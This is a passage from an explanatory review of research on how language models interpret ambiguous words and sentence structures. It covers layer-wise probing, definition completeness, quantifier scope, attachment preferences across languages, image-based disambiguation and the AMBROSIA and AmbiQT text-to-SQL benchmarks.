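Their first method, the logit lens, takes the list of numbers that represents a word at an intermediate layer and converts it into next-word probabilities as if that layer were the last. At each layer, they compared the two uses of a word by cosine distance and KL divergence. Cosine distance measures the angle between the two lists of numbers and is 0 when they point in the same direction. KL divergence, which Liu and colleagues used for continuations, measures how much the next-word predictions differ. The table gives typical cosine distances for words whose meanings are unrelated.

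| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The model's representations of the two uses became less similar in the middle layers and then partly converged again, while the next-word predictions kept diverging. In GPT-2, the average KL divergence between the predictions rose from 2.08 in the early layers to 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late layers. A word's two uses can therefore have fairly similar representations in the late layers, where their predictions differ most. This is possible because a small part of a word's vector can determine the next word while hardly changing the angle between the two vectors.

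The second method, activation swapping, tests cause and effect. The researchers copied a word's activations at one layer from the first sentence into the second, let the model finish, and checked how many of the ten most likely next words now matched those for the first sentence. When the word's two meanings were unrelated, the overlap was 23 to 34 percent after swaps in early layers, 66 to 79 percent in middle layers and 95 to 97 percent in late layers. The late-layer result is close to guaranteed if the model is predicting the word directly after the swapped one, because by then it has little else to predict from. The middle-layer result is more informative because it shows that much of the difference between the two sentences is already present by then.

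It is less certain that this difference is one of meaning. Scott and colleagues list "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" as a pair used with all three models, but the sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so a left-to-right model must give that word the same numbers in both. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue "river" also comes after the ambiguous word, so any difference at "bank" between this sentence and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" comes from the words before it.

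The researchers checked whether word order alone could explain the distances. In Llama, the two uses of an ambiguous word were two to four times as far apart as the two uses of "cat" in pairs like "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". But the two sentences in a control pair contain the same words, while those in an ambiguous pair mostly don't. A stricter control would use one word, with the same meaning, in two unrelated sentences.

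The researchers also disabled one layer at a time. In GPT-2 and Qwen, disabling an early layer eliminated the differences in both the numbers and the predictions. In Llama, the numbers stayed mostly distinct, but the difference in predictions collapsed whichever layer they disabled. They found no clear explanation in the models' designs. Even if the main result holds up, it applies only to words whose context settles the meaning, because every sentence was written to provide that context.

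### When the context fits both meanings

Undecided cases are hard to study with real words, because researchers rarely know how often each meaning appeared in a model's training data. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) avoided this problem by inventing words and training their own models. For example, they replaced the unrelated words "marmalade" and "structure" throughout a body of text with "structalade", which therefore had both meanings.

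For comparison, they also merged words with closely related meanings. "Papango" replaced "mango" and "papaya", and works like a general term that doesn't specify the fruit. Such words are underspecified, whereas the first kind of invented word is lexically ambiguous. The researchers made 50 words of each kind for each of two collections, one of recipes and one of simple children's stories. They then trained small six-layer models of the GPT-2 design from scratch on different versions of the texts.

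To see whether a model settles on a meaning, they compared a neutral sentence, "This is another structalade, like the other one", with versions that name one of the original words, such as "like the other marmalade". They measured the change as

shift = ½ × [(cos(x₁, y₁) − cos(x₀, y₁)) + (cos(x₂, y₂) − cos(x₀, y₂))]

x₀ is the model's representation of the neutral sentence, and x₁ and x₂ are its representations of the versions that name the first and second original word. The references y₁ and y₂ come from the neutral sentence with an original word in place of the invented one ("This is another marmalade, like the other one"). Cosine similarity (cos) is higher when two representations point in more similar directions. A positive shift means that naming a meaning moved the sentence's representation toward that meaning.

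The ambiguous words shifted in the middle layers, while the underspecified words did not shift at all. Regneri and colleagues suggest that a model may have to choose one meaning for an ambiguous word but can leave an underspecified one open. Another explanation they offer is that "papango" was already so close to "mango" that any movement would be hard to detect. The sentence naming "marmalade" also shares that word with its reference sentence, which may account for some of the shift.

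In the neutral sentences, the models' internal numbers for an ambiguous word tended toward whichever original word was more frequent in the training text. In the recipes, for example, "marmalade" appears about 20 times as often as "structure". This is the most direct evidence about default readings in these experiments, though the models were very small and the result doesn't show that they acted on this tendency.

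An idealised calculation shows how such a tendency could determine a model's reading of an instruction. Suppose "paper" meant printer supplies nine times as often as newspapers in the training text. If the rest of the instruction fits both meanings equally well, the odds stay at 9 to 1 for printer supplies. If it fits newspapers three times better, the odds are still 3 to 1 for printer supplies (9 × 1/3 = 3). A model that always gave its most likely answer would then choose printer supplies every time, even though the only clue in the instruction favours newspapers. Real models may not combine evidence this simply, but the translations that Mo and colleagues sampled show that a model can pick the same reading every time.

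Ambiguous and underspecified invented words both made the next word easier to predict overall when they replaced every occurrence of the originals in training. The gain closely followed the fall in the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This fits the argument by Piantadosi and colleagues that reusing words is efficient, but part of the gain is automatic. A model that predicts "papango" no longer has to choose between mango and papaya, and the accuracy score doesn't reflect the lost distinction.

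The overall gain disappeared when the researchers replaced only half of the occurrences, which is closer to real language, where ambiguous words coexist with clearer alternatives. With either full or half replacement, models predicted batches of text containing the ambiguous words less accurately than other batches. Batches with underspecified words were easier to predict than average when all the original words were replaced, but not significantly different from average when half of them remained.

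### What models leave out of a definition

Ellinger and colleagues tested much larger models and gave them no context. They asked five models (DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B) to define 164 English nouns. Each noun has clearly distinct meanings and appears with at least two meanings in a large annotated collection of texts. Each model received a plain request ("What is the definition of 'bat'?"), the same request with "in simple language" added, and "Explain 'bat' like I am 5 years old".

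An answer counted as complete if it gave every meaning in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, with closely related meanings grouped together. It also counted as complete if it mentioned that other meanings exist or asked for the context. The table shows the range across the five models, in percent.

| Request | Gave every meaning | Flagged other meanings or asked | Complete (either or both) |
|---|---|---|---|
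| Plain | 37–54 | 23–78 | 69–84 |
| Simple language | 17–31 | 5–26 | 22–44 |
| Like I am 5 | 1–9 | 0–10 | 1–16 |

Completeness fell most for GPT-4o mini, from 78 percent to 22 percent and then 1 percent. Its plain definition of "bat" covered the animal and the sports equipment, but its simple definition covered only the animal. When definitions were incomplete, all the models favoured the more common meanings.

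The scoring is lenient, since an incomplete list of meanings counts as complete if it includes a phrase like "some of the primary definitions". GPT-4o mini also graded the answers. On a sample, it agreed with a human 93 percent of the time about whether an answer gave one meaning or several, and 86 percent of the time about whether the answer said that others exist. Errors of that size can't explain a drop from 78 to 1 percent.

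Missing knowledge can't explain the drop either, because adding "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning" to the prompt raised completeness for the five-year-old's version by 29 to 51 percentage points, to between 30 and 59 percent. On the plain request, the reminder raised four models' scores but lowered GPT-4o mini's by 17 points. GPT-4o mini covered slightly more meanings with the reminder, so it probably flagged the remaining ones less often.

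Training had a similar effect to the reminder. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer complete answers, using only 116 pairs of better and worse definitions. On words outside the training set, completeness rose from 50 to 76 percent for simple language. Nearly all of that gain came from flagging that other meanings exist, as the share of answers that gave every meaning rose by only 2 points. The researchers did not test words with a single meaning, so the trained model may now warn about other meanings that don't exist.

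Ellinger and colleagues argue that a simple explanation for a five-year-old who asks about bats can still mention that the word has other meanings, even if one meaning might serve the child well. The requests in their study are real instructions, but the model has to explain a word rather than carry out a task described with it, so a list of meanings is a full answer.

### Words with several meanings in ordinary questions

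In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) found only a weak association between ambiguous words and wrong answers. They examined 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. A language model labelled each question for 17 features, including whether it contained words with several meanings and whether it lacked specific details. The researchers then had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o answer six rewordings of each question. They classed the question as safe if none of the answers was wrong, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were.

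After adjustment for the other features, words with several meanings multiplied the odds of a riskier class by 1.10, and lack of specificity multiplied them by 2.38. If 20 percent of otherwise similar questions were risky, words with several meanings would raise that share to about 22 percent, and lack of specificity would raise it to about 37 percent.

The low figure for ambiguous words may mean that context usually makes their meaning clear. Most common words have several dictionary meanings, so the label probably covers many questions that nobody would misread. The method could also hide some harm, because a rewording can replace the ambiguous word with a clearer one before the question reaches GPT-4o. Watson and colleagues caution that their results are associations and don't prove that any feature causes errors.

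Underspecification looks harmful here, but it made text easier to predict in Regneri and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because writing "fruit" is easier than choosing between mango and papaya, while a question that leaves out the year or the country may have no single right answer.

### An instruction with two live meanings

None of these experiments gave a model a task in which an ambiguous word matched two real things, so what follows about the instruction "cancel the paper order" is inference. If an office has both a newspaper subscription and an order for printer paper, and the prompt doesn't indicate which one is meant, the model will probably choose the meaning that was more common in its training text. Small models trained on invented words favored the more common meaning, as did larger models when they gave incomplete definitions. Even if "paper" in this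 phrase usually means printer paper in the training text, that reading could be wrong in an office that rarely prints.

This prediction could fail. Chat models receive further training after learning from general text, which may change their defaults. An agent that can open the order records also has more context than the sentence alone. If it finds only one open order that fits "paper", the ambiguity disappears, though the model may still cancel the wrong thing if the user had forgotten about that order. If it finds two, both meanings are possible, and the agent can't tell from the records which one the user meant. AmbiQT, a test with database requests, creates a similar situation with column names that fit the same word.

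A user who asks for a short, simple confirmation may also be less likely to learn that there was another paper order, just as users who asked for simple definitions saw fewer meanings. A standing reminder that words can have several meanings might help, but it had a mixed effect on GPT-4o mini, so it is worth testing on actual tasks first. Watson and colleagues recommend specifying the meaning in the request, for instance by saying whether "Java" is the language or the island. This adds only a word or two, but it depends on the user noticing the second meaning.

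## Which sentence structure do models choose?

An instruction can be ambiguous even when every word in it is clear. In "move the files with the script", a model has to choose whether "with the script" attaches to "move" or to "the files".

Experiments on default readings test whether a model's default is the reading most people would choose, and whether the model can still mention the other reading, ask about it or switch to it after learning more. These two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose 70 percent of people take an instruction one way. A model that gives that reading a probability of 99 percent matches the majority, but it will almost never act on what the other 30 percent meant.

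### How to measure a default

In the simplest test, a forced choice, researchers show the model an ambiguous sentence and its two readings and ask it to pick one. People can take the same test, so their choices are easy to compare with the model's, but the answer doesn't show whether the model would also accept the other reading.

Each probing question tests one reading, for example "Does the script do the moving?" or "Do the files come with the script?" A model that answers "yes" to both may accept both readings, or it may just tend to say "yes".

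Researchers can also have the model translate an ambiguous sentence into a formal language in which each expression has only one meaning. The translation, such as a database query, shows which reading the model chose. Agents do something similar when they turn instructions into commands. However, a model can fail the test because it is bad at writing the formal language.

Finally, researchers can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to texts expressing each reading. The comparison shows how strongly the model favors one reading, but anything else that makes one text more likely also affects the result.

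### Translating ambiguous sentences into logic

*Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) used both translation and probabilities. Its test set, AMP, covers ambiguity in prepositional phrases ("the man saw the boy with the telescope"), conjunctions ("the man drank and ate or swam"), pronouns ("Mary saw the woman and she smiled") and two orders of quantifiers ("every cow saw a dog" and "a cow saw every dog").

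In standard logic, the two readings of "every cow saw a dog" are:

Each cow saw some dog: ∀x (cow(x) → ∃y (dog(y) ∧ saw(x, y)))

All the cows saw the same dog: ∃y (dog(y) ∧ ∀x (cow(x) → saw(x, y)))

∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The first formula gives the surface reading, in which the quantifiers take scope in the order of the words. The second gives the inverse reading, which reverses that order. AMP's own formulas are longer because they treat each act of seeing as an event. They also use ∧ where standard logic has →, so, taken strictly, they imply that everything is a cow. This matters little for the test because the models only had to follow the pattern in their prompts.

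The prompts contained the parts needed for both translations but no ambiguous examples. Before the telescope sentence, for instance, the prompt gave separate translations of "the boy saw the man", "the boy saw with the telescope" and "the boy with the telescope". The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-3.5 and the open model Codegen-16B, on 200 sentences of each type.

GPT-3.5 almost always treated the telescope as the instrument and allowed each cow to see a different dog. For prepositional phrases and both quantifier orders, no model's five most likely outputs ever included correct translations of both readings. Codegen-16B had the best result, with both readings correct for 15 percent of the conjunction sentences. The five outputs tended to be variations of one formula, and the researchers think a method that encourages more varied outputs might have done better. Some models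 also struggled with the logic itself, and Llama-13B never produced a correct translation of either reading.

To measure a model's leaning without relying on its ability to write logic, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave it both correct translations and recorded the probability it assigned to each successive piece of text. They took the lowest probability in each translation, p₀ and p₁, and calculated

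P(first reading) = p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

For example, if the lowest probabilities are 0.02 and 0.18, the first reading gets 10 percent. The result compares only these two translations, so a high share doesn't mean the model was likely to write either of them. Models tended to put nearly all the probability on one reading for prepositional phrases and both quantifier orders, but split it more evenly for pronouns and conjunctions.

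Three people then chose between readings, written in plain English, for each of 80 sentences. They all agreed on 42 and split on 38. They mostly preferred the surface reading for both quantifier orders, and so did Codegen-16B. For prepositional phrases, their choices depended on the words, so they confidently read some phrases as instruments and others as belonging to the noun. Codegen-16B gave most of these sentences the same extreme probability. Its probabilities therefore did not reflect which sentences people found doubtful.

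### Bringing back the other reading

A model with a strong default may still be able to use the other reading. In a second experiment, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues put ten solved ambiguous sentences in each prompt and varied how many used the first reading, from none to all ten. For scope ambiguities, the share of the 2-billion-parameter Codegen model's outputs that used the first reading matched the share of examples that did almost exactly.

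The researchers also measured the average squared gap between the probability a model gave the first reading and that reading's share of the examples. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave each reading 50 percent would score 0.10. The researchers describe the models as surprisingly good at matching the mix of readings, but the scores varied by type of ambiguity. Scores for scope were clearly better than 0.10, at 0.03 to 0.06, while those for prepositional phrases were only slightly better, at 0.06 to 0.09. For pronouns, the three larger Codegen models scored exactly 0.10.

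So a few examples can change a model's default interpretation, at least for scope. A company that gives its model worked examples of instructions may change the default by accident. If every example takes "a reviewer" to mean one reviewer for all documents, the model may stop interpreting the phrase as a separate reviewer for each.

### Scope in English and Chinese

Other results on scope depend heavily on the method. In *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2025) compared probabilities in English and Chinese. They describe earlier work by Kamath and colleagues (2024) as limited to English "every … a" sentences, so they added "a … every" sentences and Chinese translations.

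They placed each sentence after a short story that fitted either the surface or the inverse reading. "Every child climbed a tree", for instance, followed a story in which each of three children climbed a different tree, or one that fitted the same-tree reading. They then calculated the sentence's surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(sentence | story)

A lower value means the model gave the sentence a higher probability after that story. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people rated such sentences on a seven-point scale.

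The seven models were small or old, with at most 7 billion parameters. For English sentences like "Every child climbed a tree", most models preferred the surface reading, as people do. The English Llama model, for example, had an average surprisal of 3.1 after surface stories and 3.4 after inverse ones. For sentences like "A child climbed every tree", the preference reversed. Llama's surprisal was 4.4 after surface stories, in which one child climbs all the trees, and 4.0 after inverse stories, in which different children climb them. People prefer the surface reading here too, and in English their preference is even stronger than for "every … a".

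Both stories the models favoured have several children climbing different trees. Such a story may make any sentence about children and trees more likely, whatever its scope. In AMP, Codegen-16B favoured the surface reading of "a cow saw every dog", which also suggests that the stories may have contributed to the reversal. But the models were different, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The method is also weak at showing that the inverse reading is available. If all the children climbed the same tree, "every child climbed a tree" is true under the surface reading too. A model can therefore assign the sentence a high probability after a same-tree story without using the inverse reading. Fang and colleagues mention this overlap as a reason people accept inverse readings of "every … a" more easily than those of "a … every".

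Linguists have traditionally said that the Chinese versions allow only the surface reading, although some experiments suggest that speakers can accept the inverse reading. People rated inverse readings lower in Chinese than in English. Of the seven models, only the two BERT models consistently showed this difference, and four of the others gave inverse readings a higher probability in Chinese. However, the English GPT-2 model also had lower surprisal for surface readings in Chinese (1.9, versus 3.4 in English), so its Chinese figures probably reflect how it processes Chinese text more than how it handles scope.

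### Who had the rifle?

People use the surrounding text to decide where a phrase attaches. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do the same with sentences like "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle". The preceding sentence introduced either one poacher or two. With two poachers, "with a rifle" can identify which one the hunter killed, and earlier studies found that people then attach the phrase to the noun before it more often.

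The researchers asked either "Did the hunter use a rifle?" or "Did the dangerous poacher have a rifle?" They counted a "no" to one question as support for the other reading. They used 32 sets of sentences and ran each item 1,000 times with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and with Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

ChatGPT attached the phrase to the verb in 94 percent of cases and Vicuna in 63 percent. People also tend to attach such phrases to the verb, but Cai and colleagues had no human percentages for this test, so we can't tell whether 94 percent is too high. The number of poachers made no significant difference to either model in the main analysis. For ChatGPT, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because "dangerous" may already have identified the poacher, leaving nothing for "with a rifle" to add. The researchers dropped the adjective for Vicuna, and its overall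 result was still not significant, but an effect of context appeared when they excluded sentences that earlier papers had used as examples.

When asked whether the hunter used a rifle, both models answered "yes" about 97 percent of the time. When asked whether the poacher had one, ChatGPT answered "yes" only 9 percent of the time, and Vicuna 72 percent. Vicuna's 63 percent average therefore doesn't mean that it took the phrase to describe the poacher in over a third of cases.

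Cai and colleagues suggest that the models may retain both readings. Vicuna's answers are consistent with that explanation, but also with a tendency to answer "yes". Asking about something the sentence doesn't mention, such as whether the poacher had a knife, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

*Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) found that models' answers also depend on the question when the ambiguity is in a pronoun rather than in sentence structure. For example, when a sentence describes someone attaching an engine to a boxcar and sending "it" to London, people tend to take "it" as the train formed by the two. In the paper's illustration, a model asked to list everything "it" could refer to names only the engine, but says "it" can mean the train when asked about the train directly. In the experiments, three small open models sometimes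 recognised the possible referents but struggled to identify ambiguity without direct instruction.

Context's lack of effect could matter for an instruction like "delete the report with the macro". If a folder holds two reports and only one contains a macro, "with the macro" probably identifies the report to delete. A model that always attached the phrase to the verb would instead try to run the macro to delete a report.

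### Relative clauses across languages

A voice assistant might hear the instruction "Play the cover of the song that features the famous violinist". The relative clause "that features the famous violinist" can modify either "cover" or "song", so the violinist may play on the cover or on the original. The example comes from *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025), although the paper's test sentences were statements.

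English speakers tend to attach the clause to the nearer noun, here "song", while Japanese and Korean speakers tend to attach it to the farther one. *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025), a second study by the same four researchers, uses a new set of sentences called MultiWho. Both studies tested GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of the time it chose the farther noun. The MultiWho results are given as a range because the researchers varied the order of the answers.

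| Language | Usual human choice in earlier studies | First study | MultiWho |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | nearer | 1 | 15–25 |
| Spanish | farther in most studies | 22 | 32–48 |
| Japanese | farther | 70 | 28–40 |
| Korean | farther | 4 | 26–30 |

The first study lists Spanish among the languages whose speakers prefer the farther noun, but treats Spanish speakers as preferring the nearer one when it discusses results. MultiWho classifies them as preferring the farther noun.

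GPT-4o matched people in English in both studies, but its default in Japanese differed between them. The first study had to exclude more than half of the answers in each of Japanese and Korean because models had failed to identify the relative clause correctly, so its figures for those languages are unreliable. Models disagreed even where nearly all answers were usable. In Spanish, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the farther noun 88 percent of the time, four times as often as GPT-4o.

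MultiWho reports that models generally answered consistently regardless of the order of the options, but its figures show some large exceptions. In Korean, Llama 3.1 chose the farther noun 23 percent of the time with the options in one order and 55 percent with the order reversed. A forced-choice test that used only one order could have identified either noun as the Korean default, depending on the order.

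### The pull of world knowledge

MultiWho also tested how much general knowledge changes the choice. In "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", either the son or the man could have the beard. Changing "man" to "woman" favours the son, and changing "son" to "daughter" favours the man. Sixty-five native English speakers and three models took the English test. The table shows the percentage of times they attached the clause to the farther noun.

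| | No clue | Clue favours farther noun | Clue favours nearer noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 64 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 74 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 58 | 5 |

When there was no clue, the models favoured the same reading as people, but more strongly. A clue favouring the farther noun raised the share choosing that noun by 37 percentage points for people, 42 for Llama, 55 for GPT-4o and 57 for Claude.

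Lee and colleagues conclude that models apply world knowledge rigidly, while people are flexible enough to accept unlikely readings, such as a woman with a beard. But Claude also accepted the less plausible reading in 27 percent of the sentences where the clue favoured the farther noun, so it was rigid only when world knowledge agreed with its default reading. Some of the people's unusual answers may also have been lapses in attention during a 35-minute test.

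A model may therefore follow a plausible reading of an instruction instead of the one the user meant. In "email the assistant of the manager who approved the budget", it may attach "who approved the budget" to the manager because managers usually approve budgets, even if the user meant the assistant. These studies force a choice between readings, so they can't show whether the model still treated the other reading as possible.

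### Does an image change the choice?

People often have information beyond the sentence itself. *LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026) tests whether models that accept images can use a picture to choose between sentence structures. The benchmark has 700 ambiguous sentences in seven categories, with a separate generated image for each reading. For "a horse and a bird flying", one image shows both animals flying and the other shows only the bird flying. The model receives the sentence, one image and the possible readings, and must choose the reading that fits the image.

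The researchers scored each image and also counted the share of sentences for which the model got every image right. The second score shows whether the choice changes with the picture, because a model that always picks the same reading of a sentence with two readings gets 50 percent of the images right but 0 percent of the sentences. The table gives both scores, in percent, for four of the categories. People who chose between the same readings were right for about 93 percent of all images.

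| Ambiguity | GPT-5.2: images | GPT-5.2: sentences | Gemini 3.1 Pro: images | Gemini 3.1 Pro: sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 94 | 89 | 94 | 88 |
| Adjective before joined nouns | 88 | 76 | 91 | 82 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | 71 | 37 | 83 | 67 |
| Grouping with "and" and "or" | 73 | 31 | 85 | 60 |

These models are much newer than those in the other experiments. With prepositional phrases, GPT-5.2 switched readings correctly for 89 of 100 sentences, so the images could override whatever default it had. Sentences with "and" and "or" had three readings and three images each, which made a high sentence score harder to achieve. Even on individual images in that category, GPT-5.2 was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for people.

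On sentences with an ambiguous verb phrase, Gemma3-4B, a small open model, usually defaulted to one reading regardless of the image. It was right for 52.5 percent of the images but got both images right for only 5 percent of the sentences, which implies that it chose the same reading for both images in the other 95 percent.

GPT-5.2 did the same for 23 of the 100 adjective sentences, which resemble "delete the old logs and backups". It may have ignored the image and used its default reading, or it may have misread one of the two pictures. Either would produce nearly the same scores. Lee and colleagues read the explanations written by a different model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and found some clear misreadings. In one, the model mistook a pen tucked into a girl's clothing for one she was holding. The researchers did not run the models without images, so they can't say which reading was the default or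 how often a picture reversed it.

The test also makes the second reading easy to use, because it describes each reading. The people who checked the images never saw the ambiguous sentence and could still choose correctly by matching each picture to a description. A model could do the same without analysing the sentence. An agent that receives "delete the old logs and backups" may have a list of files as evidence, but it has no list of readings to compare with those files.

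## Can models list every reading of a request?

Full coverage measures how often a model lists every valid reading of a request, which lets the user pick the one they meant. It is hard to score when the readings are written in plain English. In AmbiEnt's generation test, for example, three people had to review each of GPT-4's rewrites. Database requests are easier to score because a program can check the answers.

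### Why database requests make a good test

A language model can translate an English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each reading of an ambiguous question becomes its own query. Saparina and Lapata chose this task for their AMBROSIA benchmark because anyone can run the queries and inspect the results, and because models already do well on ordinary SQL benchmarks. They hoped the task would therefore test how well models handle ambiguity rather than how well they write code.

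Their definition of ambiguity requires at least two fitting queries that return different results. If f(s) is the set of queries that fit the question s, counting queries with the same results only once, then s is ambiguous when:

|f(s)| ≥ 2

"What activities does each gym offer?" meets this definition in a database where the gyms share an activity. Suppose the North gym offers yoga and spinning, and the South gym offers yoga and boxing. Under the distributive reading, the question is about each gym separately, so the query returns four rows, two per gym. Under the collective reading, the question is about what all the gyms have in common. That query counts the gyms offering each activity and returns only activities whose count equals the total number of gyms, which here is just yoga.

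AMBROSIA's main example of attachment ambiguity is a request for the screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract. With high attachment, the contract applies to both groups, so the query returns only the screenwriters and editors who have one. With low attachment, it applies only to the editors, so the query returns every screenwriter and only the editors who have one. "Delete the old logs and backups" is ambiguous in the same way, since "old" can describe both the logs and the backups or only the logs.

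In SQL, the two readings may differ by a single pair of brackets. Another question in AMBROSIA asks for "all banquet halls and conference rooms with a 200 person capacity". Simplified, the conditions in its two queries are:

High attachment: (banquet hall OR conference room) AND capacity = 200

Low attachment: banquet hall OR conference room AND capacity = 200

SQL applies AND before OR, so the second condition limits capacity only for the conference rooms. Both queries run without an error, and someone who sees only the list of rooms can't tell there was another reading.

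### What AMBROSIA found in 2024

AMBROSIA has 1,277 ambiguous questions about 846 databases. Of these questions, 501 have a scope ambiguity, 362 have an attachment ambiguity, and 414 are what Saparina and Lapata call vague. For example, "Where are the clinics located?" is vague because it could be a request for the neighbourhood, the city or both. The vague questions, about a third of the benchmark, are not structurally ambiguous, and none of the 1,277 questions are lexically ambiguous.

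A small language model built the databases around facts that allow more than one reading, such as gyms that offer the same class. For the scope and attachment questions, native English speakers who knew SQL or database management then reworded templates into natural questions. They also wrote an unambiguous version of each reading, which lets researchers test whether a model can write each query separately.

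The databases have only three to five rows per table. *ARCS* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, also criticises AMBROSIA and similar tests for having at most one ambiguity per question and only two or three readings. Real instructions can be harder; "Copy the files in the folder with the script", for example, has five parses.

Saparina and Lapata tested six models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. They gave each model the whole database, warned that the question might be ambiguous and asked for a query for each reading. Llama 3 70B had the best recall, the share of valid readings that a model finds. It found 30.7 percent of the readings of ambiguous questions, compared with 64.5 percent for unambiguous ones. It found every reading for only 1.9 percent of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o did so for 0.4 percent. Recall is much higher because finding one of two readings earns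 half credit.

Extra guidance helped only a little. With one solved example in the prompt, full coverage rose to 3.7 percent for Llama and 4.5 percent for GPT-4o. Llama reached 3.0 percent when the prompt included examples and definitions of all three kinds of ambiguity. Taking Llama's five most probable outputs, instead of asking it for several queries, resulted in 1.4 percent full coverage.

When Llama got at least one query right, it chose the distributive reading for about 83 percent of scope questions and high attachment for about 98 percent of attachment questions. If it also chose high attachment for the logs instruction, it would apply "old" to the backups as well and spare last night's backup. That would be wrong for a user who wanted every backup deleted, but less harmful than deleting a backup the user wanted to keep.

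### Missing readings or faulty queries?

A model can fail to cover both readings because it overlooks one or because it can't write the query. The next table shows Llama 3 70B's results by category, in percent.

| Category | Recall, unambiguous versions | Recall, ambiguous questions | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 90.4 | 41.5 | 2.9 |
| Attachment | 24.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| Vagueness | 69.4 | 35.6 | 4.6 |

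Faulty queries seriously confound the attachment results. Llama wrote the correct query for only 24 percent of the unambiguous versions, so it could hardly have covered both readings of many ambiguous questions, even if it had noticed them all. The 98 percent figure for high attachment is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only the questions for which Llama got at least one query right. Given a recall of 12.7 percent and two readings per question, that is only about a quarter of the attachment questions. The low-attachment queries may also have been harder to write.

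Scope ambiguity is a much cleaner test. Each scope question has two unambiguous versions, and Llama failed on 9.6 percent of these versions. Even if every failure fell on a different question, it could write both queries for at least 80.8 percent of the questions (100 − 2 × 9.6). Given the ambiguous questions, it produced both queries for 2.9 percent. Its recall implies that it gave exactly one correct reading for about 77 percent, so most of the missing scope readings were ones it could have turned into queries.

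Some of the apparently faulty queries are also reasonable. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for lobbies or terraces that "can accommodate 500 people". AMBROSIA's reference query looks for a size of exactly 500, so a query for 500 or more counts as wrong. A query can also lose credit for returning a helpful extra column.

### Listing the readings before writing the queries

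Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, split the task in two. A model first writes the readings in plain English, and another model then turns each one into SQL. The method has four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B receives the database and the question and lists every reading it can think of. Saparina and Lapata expect this list to contain mostly default readings.
2. An infilling model, which is another copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training, receives the same material plus the list. It adds the readings that are missing or states that the list is complete.
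3. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model specialised in code, writes a query for each reading.
4. A program runs the queries. Readings with identical results count as duplicates and can be dropped.

The infilling model needs examples of incomplete lists and the items missing from them. Saparina and Lapata made these from AmbiQT, a benchmark that Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) created by modifying the databases in Spider, a widely used set of database questions. For example, AmbiQT might replace a column of singers' names with two columns, "artist_name" and "performer_name", so that "show the name of each singer" fits either. Other AmbiQT questions have two suitable tables, two places that store the same fact, or a total that the database has already calculated.

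For the singer question, a language model rewrites the request as two reference readings, one with "artist name" and one with "performer name". Suppose the default list contains only the artist-name reading. The code model turns that reading into a query, and a program compares its results with those of AmbiQT's two correct queries. The performer-name result is missing, so the infilling model learns to produce the performer-name reading. Because the program compares results, it doesn't have to judge whether two English sentences mean the same thing. Saparina and Lapata prepared about 5,000 questions with reference readings in this way.

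The table gives the main results in percent. "At least one" is the share of questions for which a method found any valid reading.

| Method | AmbiQT, full coverage | AMBROSIA, at least one | AMBROSIA, full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the queries directly | 12.3 | 29.4 | 0.9 |
| Write them directly, after training on AmbiQT | 63.2 | 38.0 | 0.4 |
| List the readings, then write queries | 26.0 | 81.9 | 16.9 |
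| List, infill, then write queries | 53.2 | 84.4 | 18.8 |
| Write queries from the correct readings | – | 75.2 | 49.0 |

Most of the improvement on AMBROSIA appears before the infilling step, when full coverage rises from 0.9 to 16.9 percent. But the methods that list readings also use a stronger model to write the SQL. The same switch raised accuracy on unambiguous AMBROSIA questions from 35.9 to 75.1 percent, so better query writing must explain a good part of the gain on ambiguous questions.

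Infilling added 27 points on AmbiQT but only 2 on AMBROSIA. Its training examples came from AmbiQT, where a second reading usually means another column or table, and they seem to have taught it little about scope or attachment. Training a model on AmbiQT to write the queries directly worked even better on AmbiQT but failed almost completely on AMBROSIA. High coverage on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model can list the readings of requests in general.

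The last row gives the best evidence on the confound. Given the correct readings, the code model wrote all the right queries for 49.0 percent of AMBROSIA's questions. The other half failed because of faulty queries or overly strict scoring. With the same code model, better lists of readings could raise the score from 18.8 percent to roughly 49 percent, a gain of about 30 points.

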